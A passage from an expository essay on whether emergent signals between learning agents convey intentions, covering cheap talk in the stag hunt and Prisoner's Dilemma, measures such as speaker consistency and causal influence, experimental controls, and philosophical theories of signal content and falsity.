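| Stag hunt, move first | 147 of 180 | 84 of 147 (57%) | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 71 of 90 | 7 of 71 (10%) | 2 of 19 (11%) |

When senders in the stag hunt signalled before choosing their move, both players cooperated after 282 of the 315 promises to cooperate. Without signals, only 16% of pairs cooperated. The results fit Aumann's argument better when senders chose their move first. Of the 95 who had already chosen the safe move, 63 signalled the cooperative one, but the other 32 signalled truthfully even though they had nothing to gain by it.

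In the Prisoner's Dilemma, senders cooperated about equally often whether they had promised to cooperate or announced that they would defect. Receivers could learn practically nothing from these signals, as expected given the payoffs.

The effect of talk in the stag hunt is sometimes weaker. Charness reports an experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton in which both players sent signals. They played the cooperative move 42% of the time, compared with 19% when they could not communicate.

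In other experiments, talk raised cooperation even where cooperating is not an equilibrium. *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs* lists several, including one by Charness and Dufwenberg in which players promised to cooperate and did so. This may be because people dislike breaking promises, which changes the payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, defecting gains a player 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. If breaking a promise to cooperate lowered a player's payoff by more than 2, the player would keep it whatever the partner did. A neural agent that learns only from the payoffs in the table has no such penalty unless the designer adds one, so these results are weak evidence about what it will do.

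### Repetition

Repeating the Prisoner's Dilemma gives the receiver a reason to listen. Suppose after each round there is an 80% chance of another, so the game lasts five rounds on average. The table shows what a player can expect to earn in total.

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 15 | 4 |
| **Always defect** | 9 | 5 |

The choice between tit-for-tat and always defecting is a stag hunt, because each strategy is the better reply to itself. A player does better with tit-for-tat if there is more than a 1/7 chance that its partner plays it too, which is a much lower threshold than Calliope's.

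Aumann's objection still applies. A player that always defects would rather face tit-for-tat (9) than another defector (5), so it would also send "I play tit-for-tat". Farrell and Rabin make the same point about two firms considering whether to restrict output to keep prices high. They add that the proposal would become self-signalling if cheating left a firm sufficiently worse off than if the two had never tried to cooperate. In the table, the 9 would have to fall below 5.

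In a repeated game, the moves themselves can serve as signals. Harrington and Zhao, in *Signaling and Tacit Collusion in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma*, model patient and impatient players who do not know each other's type and have to start cooperating through their actions alone. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* describes strategies produced by evolutionary training for the repeated game, some of which defect once early in the match and then cooperate with opponents that use the same strategy. They wait until after the first round to defect because some opponents punish a defection there. Someone who saw only that early defection could easily expect more, but between two copies of the strategy it leads to cooperation.

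*Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk* (Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman, 2010) shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium even in a single round if talk is verifiable, so that players learn each other's strategies with certainty. A player can then make its cooperation depend on the other's strategy, and a partner that plans to defect cannot hide it.

### Secret handshakes and assortment

A signal can also help cooperators find one another. A. J. Robson proposed this in 1990 in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, which describes a mutant that sends a costless signal and acts differently towards others that send it. Later authors applied this "secret handshake" to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a population where successful types become more common, it works like this:

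1. Everyone defects and nobody sends the signal. Each player earns 1.
2. A few handshakers appear. They send the signal, cooperate with anyone else who sends it, and defect against everyone else. They earn 1 against ordinary defectors, as the defectors do, but 3 with each other, so their share grows.
3. The handshakers take over. Everyone sends the signal and cooperates, earning 3.
4. A mimic appears, which sends the signal and defects. It earns 5 against a handshaker, where another handshaker would earn 3. Against a fellow mimic it earns 1, where a handshaker would earn 0. The mimics take over.
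5. Everyone now sends the signal and defects, earning 1 again. If sending it has even a small cost, defectors that do not bother with it earn slightly more and replace the mimics. The population is back at the start.

*Observations on Cooperation* (2020) describes this cycle for a slightly costly signal. But cooperation keeps returning. Wiseman and Yilankaya show in *Cooperation, secret handshakes, and imitation in the prisoners' dilemma* that cooperation occurs a positive fraction of the time in their version of the repeated game, even as mutations become extremely rare.

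Robson's own argument was about games with more than one stable outcome, where the handshake replaces a worse outcome with a better one. Mimics are less of a problem in such games. In the stag hunt, a mimic that sends the signal but hunts rabbits earns 8 against a handshaker, while handshakers earn 9 with each other, so a rare mimic does not spread.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same symbol goes with cooperation in step 3 and with defection in step 5. A researcher who labelled it "cooperate" based on one stage of the cycle would be wrong about the next. Even while the label fits, it may overstate what the symbol means. *Homophily, heterophily and the diversity of messages among decision-making individuals* describes cheap-talk games in which players can base their responses solely on whether a partner's message matches their own. A symbol used this way works like a badge, and any other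 symbol would do if the same players used it.

*Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation* (Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms, 2011) studies how such signals and cooperation evolve together. More symbols should help cooperators, because new handshakers can start again with a symbol the mimics do not yet use.

Mimics also do worse under assortment, where players meet their own kind more often than by chance. A rare mimic that meets another mimic with probability *a* earns 5 − 4*a* on average, while the handshakers, who nearly always meet each other, earn about 3. So mimics cannot spread if *a* is above one half.

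*Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (Song, Shen and Han, 2025) reports a similar effect in simulations where players interact only with their neighbours. Players could signal an intention to cooperate before a form of the Prisoner's Dilemma. When anyone could meet anyone and success strongly affected which strategies spread, the signal did not sustain cooperation. When each player met only four neighbours on a grid, cooperation survived in many more conditions, especially if responding to signals moderately reduced a player's payoff. The players copied successful neighbours, so the simulations do not show that neural agents would learn the same thing.

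### Prosocial reward and negotiation

A designer can also change what the agents learn from. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, give an agent the reward

(1 − α) × its own payoff + α × its partner's payoff.

An agent with α = 0 is selfish, and one with α = 0.5 weighs its own payoff and its partner's equally. In the stag hunts, which had no messages, making one of the two agents prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial.

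In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, however, a prosocial reward does not make an intention signal useful. Against a cooperator, an agent gets 3 for cooperating and 5 − 5α for defecting. Against a defector, it gets 5α for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting is therefore always best when α is below 0.2, and cooperating is always best when α is above 0.4. Between those values, the best reply is to do the opposite of the partner. The receiver then has a reason to listen, but the sender always wants the receiver to believe it will defect, because the receiver would then cooperate. Agents with a strongly prosocial reward cooperate without communicating, so they need a signal only to share information other than their intentions.

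In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), two agents had to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent had its own value, from 0 to 10, for each kind of item. The other agent could not see these values, so each had information to communicate. They took turns proposing a division until one accepted, and both earned nothing if they ran out of turns.

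Selfish agents learned from the value of their own share, and prosocial agents learned from the combined value of both shares. Cao and colleagues also varied how the agents communicated. On one channel, each agent saw the other's proposal, which bound the proposer if the other accepted. On the other channel, the agents exchanged strings of arbitrary symbols, which were not binding. When only the symbols were available, an agent had to accept or refuse a proposal it could not see. The table shows how much of the highest possible joint reward the pairs earned on average.

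| Communication | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 95% |
| Symbols only | 75% | 99% |
| Proposals and symbols | 87% | 92% |

Symbols alone did not help the selfish agents. They mostly repeated one symbol in their messages and tended to propose taking everything. The prosocial agents did best with symbols alone, although they had little room to improve on the 95% they earned without communicating.

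Cao and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict each agent's hidden values from the messages and the item pool. With selfish agents, its accuracy was 21% for the first agent and 25% for the second, close to the 20% it scored without messages. With prosocial agents, its accuracy was 26% for the first agent but 81% for the second. The second agent had become the speaker and the first the listener. The speaker most clearly disclosed how much it valued the items, which is different from what it intended to do.

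Cao and colleagues take their results as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge, but their selfish agents could not remember earlier games and so could not punish a partner that had misled them. Cao and colleagues themselves suspected that repetition would make cheap talk more credible. There may also be an informative equilibrium that their training method failed to find.

In theory, cheap talk can stay informative despite some conflict of interest if it is vague. Farrell and Rabin explain this with a model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which a job applicant wants an employer to think her slightly more able than she is. If the employer took exact claims at face value, the applicant would always exaggerate a little. But if the employer distinguishes only a few broad grades of ability, claiming the next grade up may be too large an exaggeration to benefit her.

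Suppose ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the applicant wants the employer to overestimate hers by 0.05, and each side's loss is the square of the gap between the employer's estimate and the estimate that side wants. The employer can then distinguish at most three grades of ability, which run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1. If the applicant wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, no message could be informative. So when agents' interests partly conflict, even a working signal may sort what the sender knows or plans into only a few broad groups, and a label such as "I will ask for four peppers" would be too precise.

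## Measure what the symbol tells and what it changes

The weakest claim is that a symbol predicts the sender's next action. If the payoffs allow a signal to be useful and the program does not itself turn the symbol into the action, a researcher can test this claim by counting how often each action follows each symbol. A second measurement shows whether the symbol changes what the receiver does. A symbol can predict the sender's action well and still have almost no effect on the receiver.

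### Speaker consistency

Suppose an agent sends symbol 7 or symbol 3 before each move, and a researcher counts what happens in 100 rounds.

| | Then cooperates | Then defects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sends 7** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Sends 3** | 10 | 40 | 50 |

Someone who doesn't see the symbol can guess the action correctly half the time. Someone who sees it can be right 80% of the time. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

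*I* = Σ *p*(*a*, *m*) × log [ *p*(*a*, *m*) / (*p*(*a*) × *p*(*m*)) ]

The sum covers every combination of an action *a* and a message *m*. The top of the fraction is the share of rounds with that combination, and the bottom is the share to expect if messages and actions were unrelated. Here the bottom is always 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Two combinations have a share of 0.4 and two have a share of 0.1, so

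*I* = 2 × 0.4 × log 1.6 + 2 × 0.1 × log 0.4.

This comes to 0.28 bits (base-2 logarithms) or 0.19 nats (natural logarithms). The value would be 0 if the symbol were unrelated to the action, and 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, if the symbol always matched which of two equally common actions the agent took.

When *a* is the sender's own next action, this quantity is called speaker consistency. It measures positive signalling, and some philosophers build theories of content from probabilities like these. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses "speaker consistency" for the similarity between messages about the same type of event, which doesn't involve the sender's actions.

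A score of 0 does not mean that the sender is unpredictable, since an agent that always defects also scores 0. A high score can also result from too little data. Suppose a sender picks at random from 4,096 two-code sequences for 1,000 rounds. Most of the sequences it uses will appear only once, so each of those will be paired with a single action in the table and will seem to predict it perfectly.

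*Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) describes this problem in a later communication experiment, where an estimate based on whole messages reached the maximum of 1 bit but was uninformative. Liu replaced it with a separate estimate for each position in the message and checked the results with a permutation test. In this test, the researcher shuffles the messages among the rounds and recalculates the score many times. If the real score is no higher than the shuffled ones, it is not evidence of a relationship.

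### Causal influence

A researcher could apply the same formula to one agent's message and the other agent's next action. This measure, called instantaneous coordination, can produce both false positives and false negatives.

The mutual information between symbols and actions can be high even when the symbols have no influence. Suppose both agents see the payoffs, and action 1 is better for both of them in half the games and action 2 in the other half. The sender sends 7 in the first kind of game and 3 in the second. The receiver ignores the message and takes the better action. Symbol 7 then always comes before action 1 and symbol 3 before action 2, so the mutual information is one bit, but changing the message would not change what the receiver does.

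The score can also miss real influence. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes a sender that always announces its move truthfully while the payoffs change at random. The receiver's best reply to the same announcement is action 1 in some games and action 2 in others. The receiver relies on the message in every game, but over many games each message precedes both actions equally often, so the score is 0.

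Lowe and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that changes the message, the causal influence of communication. (Natasha Jaques and colleagues developed a version of it at the same time.) The one-step form works like this:

1. Take one game and hold fixed everything the receiver observes except the message.
2. Give the receiver's network each possible message in turn and record its probabilities for each action.
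3. Weight each message by the probability that the sender would send it in this game, and calculate the mutual information between the message and the receiver's action.
4. Repeat this for many games and average the results.

Suppose a receiver cooperates with probability 0.9 after symbol 7 and 0.1 after symbol 3. If the sender is equally likely to send either symbol, the causal influence is 0.37 nats. If the receiver cooperated with the same probability after both, the causal influence would be 0.

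The score from the third step also depends on how often the sender uses each symbol. If 99% of the sender's messages are symbol 7, the same receiver scores only 0.02 nats, although it responds to each symbol exactly as before. *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (2019) illustrates this problem with an agent that nearly always says one thing to a partner that repeats whatever it hears, and proposes giving every possible message the same weight. A study can usefully report both versions, because equal weights show how the receiver would respond if the message changed, and the sender's own probabilities show how much the messages matter in ordinary play.

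Even a high causal influence shows only that the receiver uses the signal. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021) applies this measure to a signal that no agent sends and that changes at regular intervals. Agents could use such a signal to take turns, as drivers use a traffic light, even though it expresses no one's intention.

### Messages that predict actions but change nothing

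Lowe and colleagues used these measures on pairs of neural agents that played matrix games, which are defined by a payoff table, like the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, one agent sent a message, the other replied, and then both acted at the same time. Both agents could see all the payoffs and both messages. They had 2, 4 or 8 actions each, with 4, 6 or 10 possible messages. Each learned from its own payoff using REINFORCE.

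When the payoffs stayed the same from round to round, the agents did not learn to communicate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they earned 1.001 per round on average, almost exactly the payoff for mutual defection, and speaker consistency was 0.000. Speaker consistency was also 0.000 in the Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to go out together but prefer different events. A message could have helped the agents coordinate, but because the game never changed, each agent could adapt to what the other usually did instead.

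Lowe and colleagues then drew new payoffs at random every round, which made the other agent's move harder to predict. Messages now predicted actions, with a speaker consistency of 0.202 in games with two actions. Their other figures suggest that they used natural logarithms, so the relationship was about as strong as in the table of 100 rounds above. In their plot of one pair's play, one agent seemed to be clearly announcing its next move.

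They also trained agents under three other conditions. In the first, each agent received a random message instead of its partner's. In the second, the part of the network that chooses messages kept its random starting weights. In the third, each agent had completely separate networks for messages and actions. The table shows speaker consistency in each case. The last row comes from a separate comparison with agents that chose their messages at random.

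| Condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Untrained message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |
| Random messages | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.016 |

Scrambling an agent's messages before they reached its partner made almost no difference to how well the original messages predicted the agent's own actions. It made no clear difference to the rewards either. When the agents had two actions to choose from, they earned 1.43 on average with normal messages and 1.42 with scrambled ones. The agents must therefore have learned to match their messages to their actions for some reason other than that it helped them communicate.

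Causal influence was also close to its minimum. Lowe and colleagues report these figures:

| | 2 actions, 4 messages | 4 actions, 6 messages | 8 actions, 10 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum possible | 1.386 | 1.792 | 2.303 |
| Average | 1.408 | 1.797 | 2.303 |
| Games within 2% of the minimum | 89.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |

The minimum values are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of possible messages. This is odd, because mutual information is 0 when two things are unrelated, and the procedure printed in the paper would also give 0 if the message had no effect. Lowe and colleagues don't explain the difference. Their program may have averaged the receiver's action probabilities over the messages when it should have added them. With four messages, *p*(*a*) would then be four times too small, and every logarithm in the formula would be too large by log 4. Because the weights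 in the formula add up to 1, the total would be too large by the same amount.

The useful number is the score's distance from the minimum, which is 0.022 with two actions, 0.005 with four and 0.000 with eight. The messages had some effect in the smallest games, where about one game in ten scored more than 2% above the minimum. Senders in these games also varied their messages, so constant messages can't fully explain the low scores. The entropy of their messages, which measures how evenly a sender spreads its choices, averaged 1.116 out of a possible 1.386.

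### Why the messages matched the actions

Each agent's messages and actions came from the same network. Its early layers turned the payoffs into internal values, called features, and two separate output layers used these features, one to choose the message and the other to choose the action. To choose good actions, the network had to learn features that differed between games that called for action 1 and games that called for action 2. The message layer used the same features, so the messages also tended to differ between the two kinds of game.

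Random weights are enough to produce this effect. Suppose a feature is +1 when the agent is about to choose action 1 and −1 when it is about to choose action 2. The message output computes each symbol's score by multiplying this feature by that symbol's weight. By chance, the weights start at 0.7 for symbol 7 and −0.7 for symbol 3. Before action 1, the scores are 0.7 and −0.7, which gives symbol 7 a probability of about 80%. Before action 2, the scores are reversed, and symbol 3 has a probability of about 80%. This matches the pattern in the 100 rounds counted earlier, although the agent has not been trained to signal.

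Lowe and colleagues found support for this explanation when they plotted the features for 100 games. Games that led to different actions formed separate groups in the shared network but not in a network used only for messages.

In games with four actions, speaker consistency was still 0.124 with separate networks, compared with 0.008 for random messages, so Lowe and colleagues go too far in saying that it disappears completely. In their repeated version of the experiment, where agents remembered the last five rounds and learned with a different algorithm, speaker consistency was 0.130 to 0.269 with shared networks and at most 0.019 with separate ones. Shared features therefore seem to explain most of the effect.

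Receivers had little reason to use the messages because they could already see both sets of payoffs. Lowe and colleagues tested this with probes, small models trained to predict something from a network's inputs or internal values. Their probes predicted the other agent's action about as well without its message as with it. The messages contained information about the sender's next action, but the receiver could get the same information from the payoffs.

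A symbol can therefore predict an action without being used to communicate it. In an agent like this, symbol 7 predicts cooperation, but the agent doesn't use the symbol to tell its partner that it will cooperate.

### Four controls

If scrambling leaves speaker consistency unchanged, the score is no evidence of communication. The other three controls help to explain why.

| Control | What the researcher does | Failure it can expose |
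|---|---|---|
| Scramble | Trains the agents while giving each receiver random messages | The symbol predicts the action even when communication is impossible |
| Replace | Changes the message after training and keeps everything else the same | The receiver ignores the message |
| Separate | Trains agents with different networks for messages and actions | Shared features make messages match actions |
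| Probe | Trains a model to predict the sender's action with and without the message | The message only repeats what the receiver already knows |

Using random messages during training shows whether the agents would develop the same pattern without communicating, while using them afterwards shows whether trained receivers depend on the messages. Switching off the channel after training is less reliable. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks can fail on unfamiliar inputs, such as a message of all zeros, even if the real messages contained nothing useful. To find out how much a channel helps, they recommend training new agents without one.

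Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, show why the choice of replacement matters. They studied language models that sent each other internal numerical states instead of words. On 60 competition maths problems, the smaller of their two models scored 15 percentage points higher with a message than without one, and 8.33 points higher with messages generated for other problems. More than half of the gain therefore did not require a message about the problem being solved.

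On 100 easier problems, a message about another problem lowered the same model's score by 6.17 points compared with no message, and switching to the right message raised it by 5.17. Because these effects almost cancelled out, the model scored only 1 point lower with the right message than with none, which could suggest that the message hardly mattered. The samples are small and some of the estimates are very uncertain, but both experiments support comparing a real message with another real message, not only with no message.

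Liu's newer experiment is a clearer case of a receiver using a symbol. In an early version, both agents always took the same action, much as in *AI Mother Tongue*, so their messages carried no information. Liu then redesigned the game so that the sender saw a private label, the receiver saw only the message, and a reward depended on identifying the label.

Over six runs with 100,000 decisions each, the receiver was right 99.9% of the time with the real message, 50.3% with a shuffled message and 50% with none. Replacing the message changed the probability of the receiver's action by 0.998 on average. In an earlier run of the same design, accuracy was only 50% after 79 training updates, but the agents succeeded after 12,500. A single negative result may therefore only mean that the agents needed more training.

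Liu also discarded an analysis that looked up actions from symbols, because the program itself read the action from the first symbol. The new result is much stronger evidence of communication than the one in *AI Mother Tongue*. But the sender communicates a label it has seen, and the receiver could use that information without the sender intending anything in particular.

Probes also have limits. In *Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments*, Wolff, Mayer and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of agents on two games. In one, a version of Pong, the agents had to keep two balls in play without seeing each other. In the other, they had to collect targets before a countdown ended. Probes given only the messages identified which Pong player was higher on the screen about 70% of the time. They predicted which target each agent would move towards almost 80% of the time, except when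 agents used the longest messages, where accuracy was 65.5%.

The second result comes closest to a signal of intention, because the probes predicted where the agents would be heading five steps later. Accuracy rose to about 90% in Pong and 95% in the target game when a probe received everything one agent observed, including the messages. But Wolff and colleagues don't report a probe that used those observations without the messages. Lowe and colleagues made that comparison and found that their agents' messages were redundant.

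### Effects beyond the next action

The standard form of speaker consistency compares a message only with the sender's next action. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent might use a symbol to announce that it will defect two rounds later, to report what its partner did last time, or to ask its partner to cooperate. If the agent's next action were the same in every case, speaker consistency would be 0. A researcher could calculate the mutual information between the message and later actions or earlier observations, but each added comparison raises the chance of finding a match by accident. Choosing the comparison before looking at the results, or testing it on new rounds, is safer.

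One-step causal influence has a similar problem. Suppose a sender announces its plan in round one and repeats it in round two. A receiver that remembers the first message may act on it in round two, so changing only the second message makes no difference. Eccles and colleagues used a version that covers all the messages so far:

entropy of the receiver's action given its history without messages − entropy of its action given its full history

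The one-step version leaves only the latest message out of the first term. Eccles and colleagues used it as a training incentive, but it did not improve on training the sender without one. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) also gives the longer version for interactions that last several steps, but that version still measures one action at a time. To find out whether a message changes a receiver's whole course of play, a researcher would have to replace the message and let the game continue. Lowe and colleagues suggest doing this with a small sample of messages, because trying every message in a long game would take too much computing.

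Averages can also hide the moments when messages matter. Wolff and colleagues replaced the messages at each step and found that the messages' influence came in short bursts. They then put random messages into different parts of the game and measured how long the agents lasted. The table shows the results for agents that sent one symbol at a time.

| Random messages | Pong, average steps | Collecting targets, average steps |
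|---|---|---|
| Never | 844.0 | 231.1 |
| When messages had little influence | 803.1 | 256.4 |
| When messages had more influence | 443.9 | 47.0 |
| Always | 460.4 | 47.0 |

Random messages did nearly all their damage at the steps where the replacement test had found more influence. The agents seem to have relied on messages mainly when they needed to coordinate. This is good evidence about when the agents used the messages they received, but weaker evidence about when they sent informative ones, because Wolff and colleagues used their probes only on the influential steps.

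Influence can also change during training. Wolff and colleagues found that messages generally became more important to their agents as performance improved. *Mastering emergent language* (2019) reports the opposite for an agent that learned to navigate with a guide's help. The guide's messages affected the agent strongly early on, but less as it got better at the task. A low influence score at the end of training therefore doesn't show that the messages never mattered.

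### Do situations with the same message have anything in common?

Even when a receiver clearly uses a symbol, the situations in which the sender chooses it may have nothing obvious in common. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, proposed a test for this called semantic consistency. A set of messages is semantically consistent if two inputs that get the same message are, on average, more alike than two inputs picked at random. In terms of variance, which measures how spread out the inputs are, the condition is:

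average variance among inputs with the same message < variance among all inputs

Suppose the sender sees one of four equally likely numbers, 1, 2, 9 or 10, and has two messages. The variance of the four numbers is 16.25. Here are two possible codes:

| Code | Message A | Message B | Average variance within a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2 | 9, 10 | 0.25 |
| Second | 1, 10 | 2, 9 | 16.25 |

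Only the first code is semantically consistent. If the receiver has to reproduce the number as closely as possible, the first code is far better. After message A, the receiver's best guess is 1.5, which is off by only 0.5. With the second code, its best guess is 5.5 after either message.

Both codes work equally well if the receiver only has to pick the right number from two candidates. Each message covers half the inputs, so a randomly chosen wrong candidate is equally likely under either code to share the right candidate's message. Ben Zion and colleagues prove more generally that an optimal code can group inputs arbitrarily when the receiver picks from randomly chosen candidates. When the receiver has to reproduce the input, they prove that every optimal code is semantically consistent, provided that the receiver can learn any response and at least one consistent code is available.

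This helps to explain how the agents trained to pick out photographs could do nearly as well with random visual noise.

Semantic consistency depends on how the researcher measures similarity. Ben Zion and colleagues used the distance between inputs, which makes sense for shapes or pictures if that distance reflects what they have in common. It may not be the right measure for payoff tables when a symbol supposedly expresses an intention to cooperate. Two very different tables could both lead the sender to cooperate, while a small change to one number could lead it to defect. The same symbol could then seem inconsistent if the researcher compares the payoffs but consistent if they compare what the sender does next.

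## Decide whether the symbol describes, commands or commits

Suppose symbol 7 has passed the earlier checks: the sender usually cooperates after sending it, and the receiver uses it. The label "please cooperate" may still fit it just as well as "I will cooperate". A theory of content should help us choose between such labels and explain how the symbol could be false.

### Content as a change in probabilities

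In his 2010 book *Signals*, Skyrms proposed that the content of a signal is a list of the changes it makes to probabilities. The list has one entry for each possible state, which Freeborn writes as

log [ P(state | signal) / P(state) ].

With base-2 logarithms, the entry is 1 if the signal doubles the state's probability, 0 if it leaves the probability unchanged, and minus infinity if it rules the state out.

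In the 100 rounds counted earlier, the sender cooperated half the time, but 80% of the time after symbol 7. The content of symbol 7 about the sender's move is therefore ⟨0.68, −1.32⟩, where the entry for cooperating is log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 and the entry for defecting is log₂(0.2/0.5) = −1.32. Weighting these entries by 0.8 and 0.2 and adding them gives 0.28 bits, the same as the mutual information in those rounds.

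Skyrms gives each signal a similar list for the receiver's acts. If the receiver cooperates 90% of the time after symbol 7 and 10% of the time after symbol 3, the list for symbol 7 is ⟨0.85, −2.32⟩. On this theory, the symbol has content about both players' moves, and neither list is more basic.

A sentence can express a signal's content only in special cases. If four states are equally likely and a signal rules out all but state 2, its list is ⟨−∞, 2, −∞, −∞⟩, which amounts to "the state is 2". Skyrms calls this propositional content. Symbol 7 rules nothing out, so it has no propositional content, and "I will cooperate" only approximates the content it does have.

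In *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, Godfrey-Smith (2012) objects that a receiver needs to know how the world probably is, not how much the probabilities have changed. He suggests listing the new probabilities instead, which for symbol 7 gives ⟨0.8, 0.2⟩. Even a signal that changed no probabilities would then have content. This seems odd, but a forecast of a 50% chance of rain can be useful even where it rains on half of all days, as long as the forecaster gives other figures on other days.

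A harder problem for both versions is that a symbol usually correlates with several things at once. Symbol 7 might correlate with cooperation, certain payoffs and the partner's last move, each of which has its own list. *The Emergence of High-Level Semantics in a Signaling Game* (Bernard, Mickus and Takamura, 2024) studies a similar ambiguity. The sender saw a picture of a simple object, such as a large red cube, and the receiver had to pick the same picture from two. A message could help by describing either the object's category or an incidental detail, such as the brightness of the background.

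Bernard and colleagues tested which the agents used by offering the receiver the original picture and another from the same category. If the receiver could still find the original, the message must have contained details of that particular picture. When the two pictures in training always came from different categories, the agents first communicated details but eventually switched to categories, although both worked equally well. A researcher could test symbol 7 in a similar way, by changing the payoffs but not the sender's move and checking whether the sender still chooses symbol 7.

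### What happens when defectors send the symbol

A forecast of rain is false if the day stays dry, but it still means rain. If symbol 7 meant whatever it correlated with, a defection after it would slightly change its meaning and could never make it false. A theory of content therefore has to separate what a symbol means from what happens each time an agent sends it.

Skyrms's list has trouble representing a symbol as false. Suppose defectors start sending symbol 7, until cooperation is no more common after it than in other rounds. Both entries in the list shrink to 0, so the symbol gradually loses its content but never becomes false.

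Skyrms does have a substitute for falsity, which he calls misinformation. A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of another one. Symbol 7 carries misinformation when a defection follows it, because it had raised the probability of cooperation from 50% to 80%. If senders systematically send misinformation and gain at the receiver's expense, Skyrms calls it deception.

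Godfrey-Smith argues that these definitions include too much. In one of Skyrms's games, the sender uses the same signal for states 1 and 2. The receiver responds with an act that gives it a payoff of 8 in either state, though it could get 10 if it knew the actual state. In state 1, the signal also raises the probability of state 2, so Skyrms counts this as misinformation and deception. But the signal amounts to "state 1 or state 2", which is true, so the sender has only withheld information.

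In *Propositional content in signalling systems*, Birch tries to repair Skyrms's theory by basing a signal's content on the probabilities at the nearest separating equilibrium, a stable pattern in which the sender uses different signals for different states. If the sender in that pattern would send symbol 7 only when cooperating, the symbol means cooperation now, and a defector who sends it is signalling something false.

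This repair needs an equilibrium in which symbol 7 goes with cooperation, but the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has none, because both players defect in every equilibrium. Birch could reasonably reply that in such a game there is no cooperation for the symbol to be about. Artiga raises a more general doubt in *Models, Information and Meaning*, arguing that signalling models teach us a lot about content but do not support the idea that meaning is simply a kind of information.

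### Content as what keeps the symbol in use

Functional theories, also called teleological or teleosemantic theories, base a symbol's meaning on why agents continue to send it and respond to it. Ruth Millikan developed an influential version. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) illustrates the idea with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. One call means "snake" because responding to it has helped monkeys when there was a snake, even if most of the calls are false alarms.

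Shea and colleagues turn this idea into a calculation:

1. Check that the signalling is at an equilibrium that some selection process maintains, and that the receiver responds differently to this signal than to at least one other.
2. Find each player's baseline, which is its average payoff if the receiver ignores all signals and always does whatever is then best for it.
3. Find the states in which the sender uses the signal and both players earn more than their baselines.
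4. For each of these states, take the smaller of the two players' gains and multiply it by the state's probability given the signal.
5. Divide the results by their total, so that they add up to 1.

In one of their examples, males advertise their quality to females, and low-quality males sometimes send the signal of high quality. The same payoffs can describe cooperators and defectors. Suppose a quarter of senders will cooperate and the rest will defect. The receiver can join the sender or stay out. It gets 2 by joining a cooperator, 0 by joining a defector and 1 by staying out. Both kinds of sender get 2 if the receiver joins and 1 if it stays out. Sending symbol 7 reduces a cooperator's payoff by 0.25 and a defector's by 0.5, while sending symbol 3 reduces neither.

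This game has an equilibrium in which all the cooperators and a third of the defectors send symbol 7, so half the senders of symbol 7 are cooperators. The receiver joins half the time after symbol 7 and stays out after symbol 3. After symbol 7, the receiver earns 1 on average whether it joins or not. A defector earns 1 on average with either symbol. A cooperator earns 1.25 on average with symbol 7 and only 1 with symbol 3, so nobody can gain by switching.

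| | Cooperator | Defector |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before any signal | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Probability after symbol 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Skyrms's informational content | 1 | −0.58 |
| Receiver's average payoff after symbol 7 (baseline 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Functional content | 1 | 0 |

Symbol 7 doubles the probability that the sender is a cooperator but does not rule out a defector, so it has no propositional content on Skyrms's theory. Its functional content is "the sender will cooperate", because only cooperators' signals leave both players better off than their baselines. Symbol 7 is therefore false when a defector sends it. Shea and colleagues count this as deception if the receiver joins, and as attempted deception if it stays out.

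A symbol can thus be false half the time and keep its content, as long as the true uses explain why receivers still respond to it. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes these "maintaining" uses from uses that would destroy the signal if they became more common. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has no maintaining uses, because the receiver defects whatever the sender does. Symbol 7 therefore has no functional content, and a defector who sends it is not sending anything false.

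The calculation sometimes gives strange results because a state counts only if it pays more than the baseline. Shea and colleagues describe a game with three equally likely states and only two signals. One signal covers states 1 and 2, and the receiver's response to it earns both players 7 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. The baseline is 4, so the functional content is "state 1". This makes the signal false every time the sender uses it in state 2, although the players are doing as well as they can with two signals. (Shea and colleagues seem to overlook this when they call the mating game their first case of false content.)

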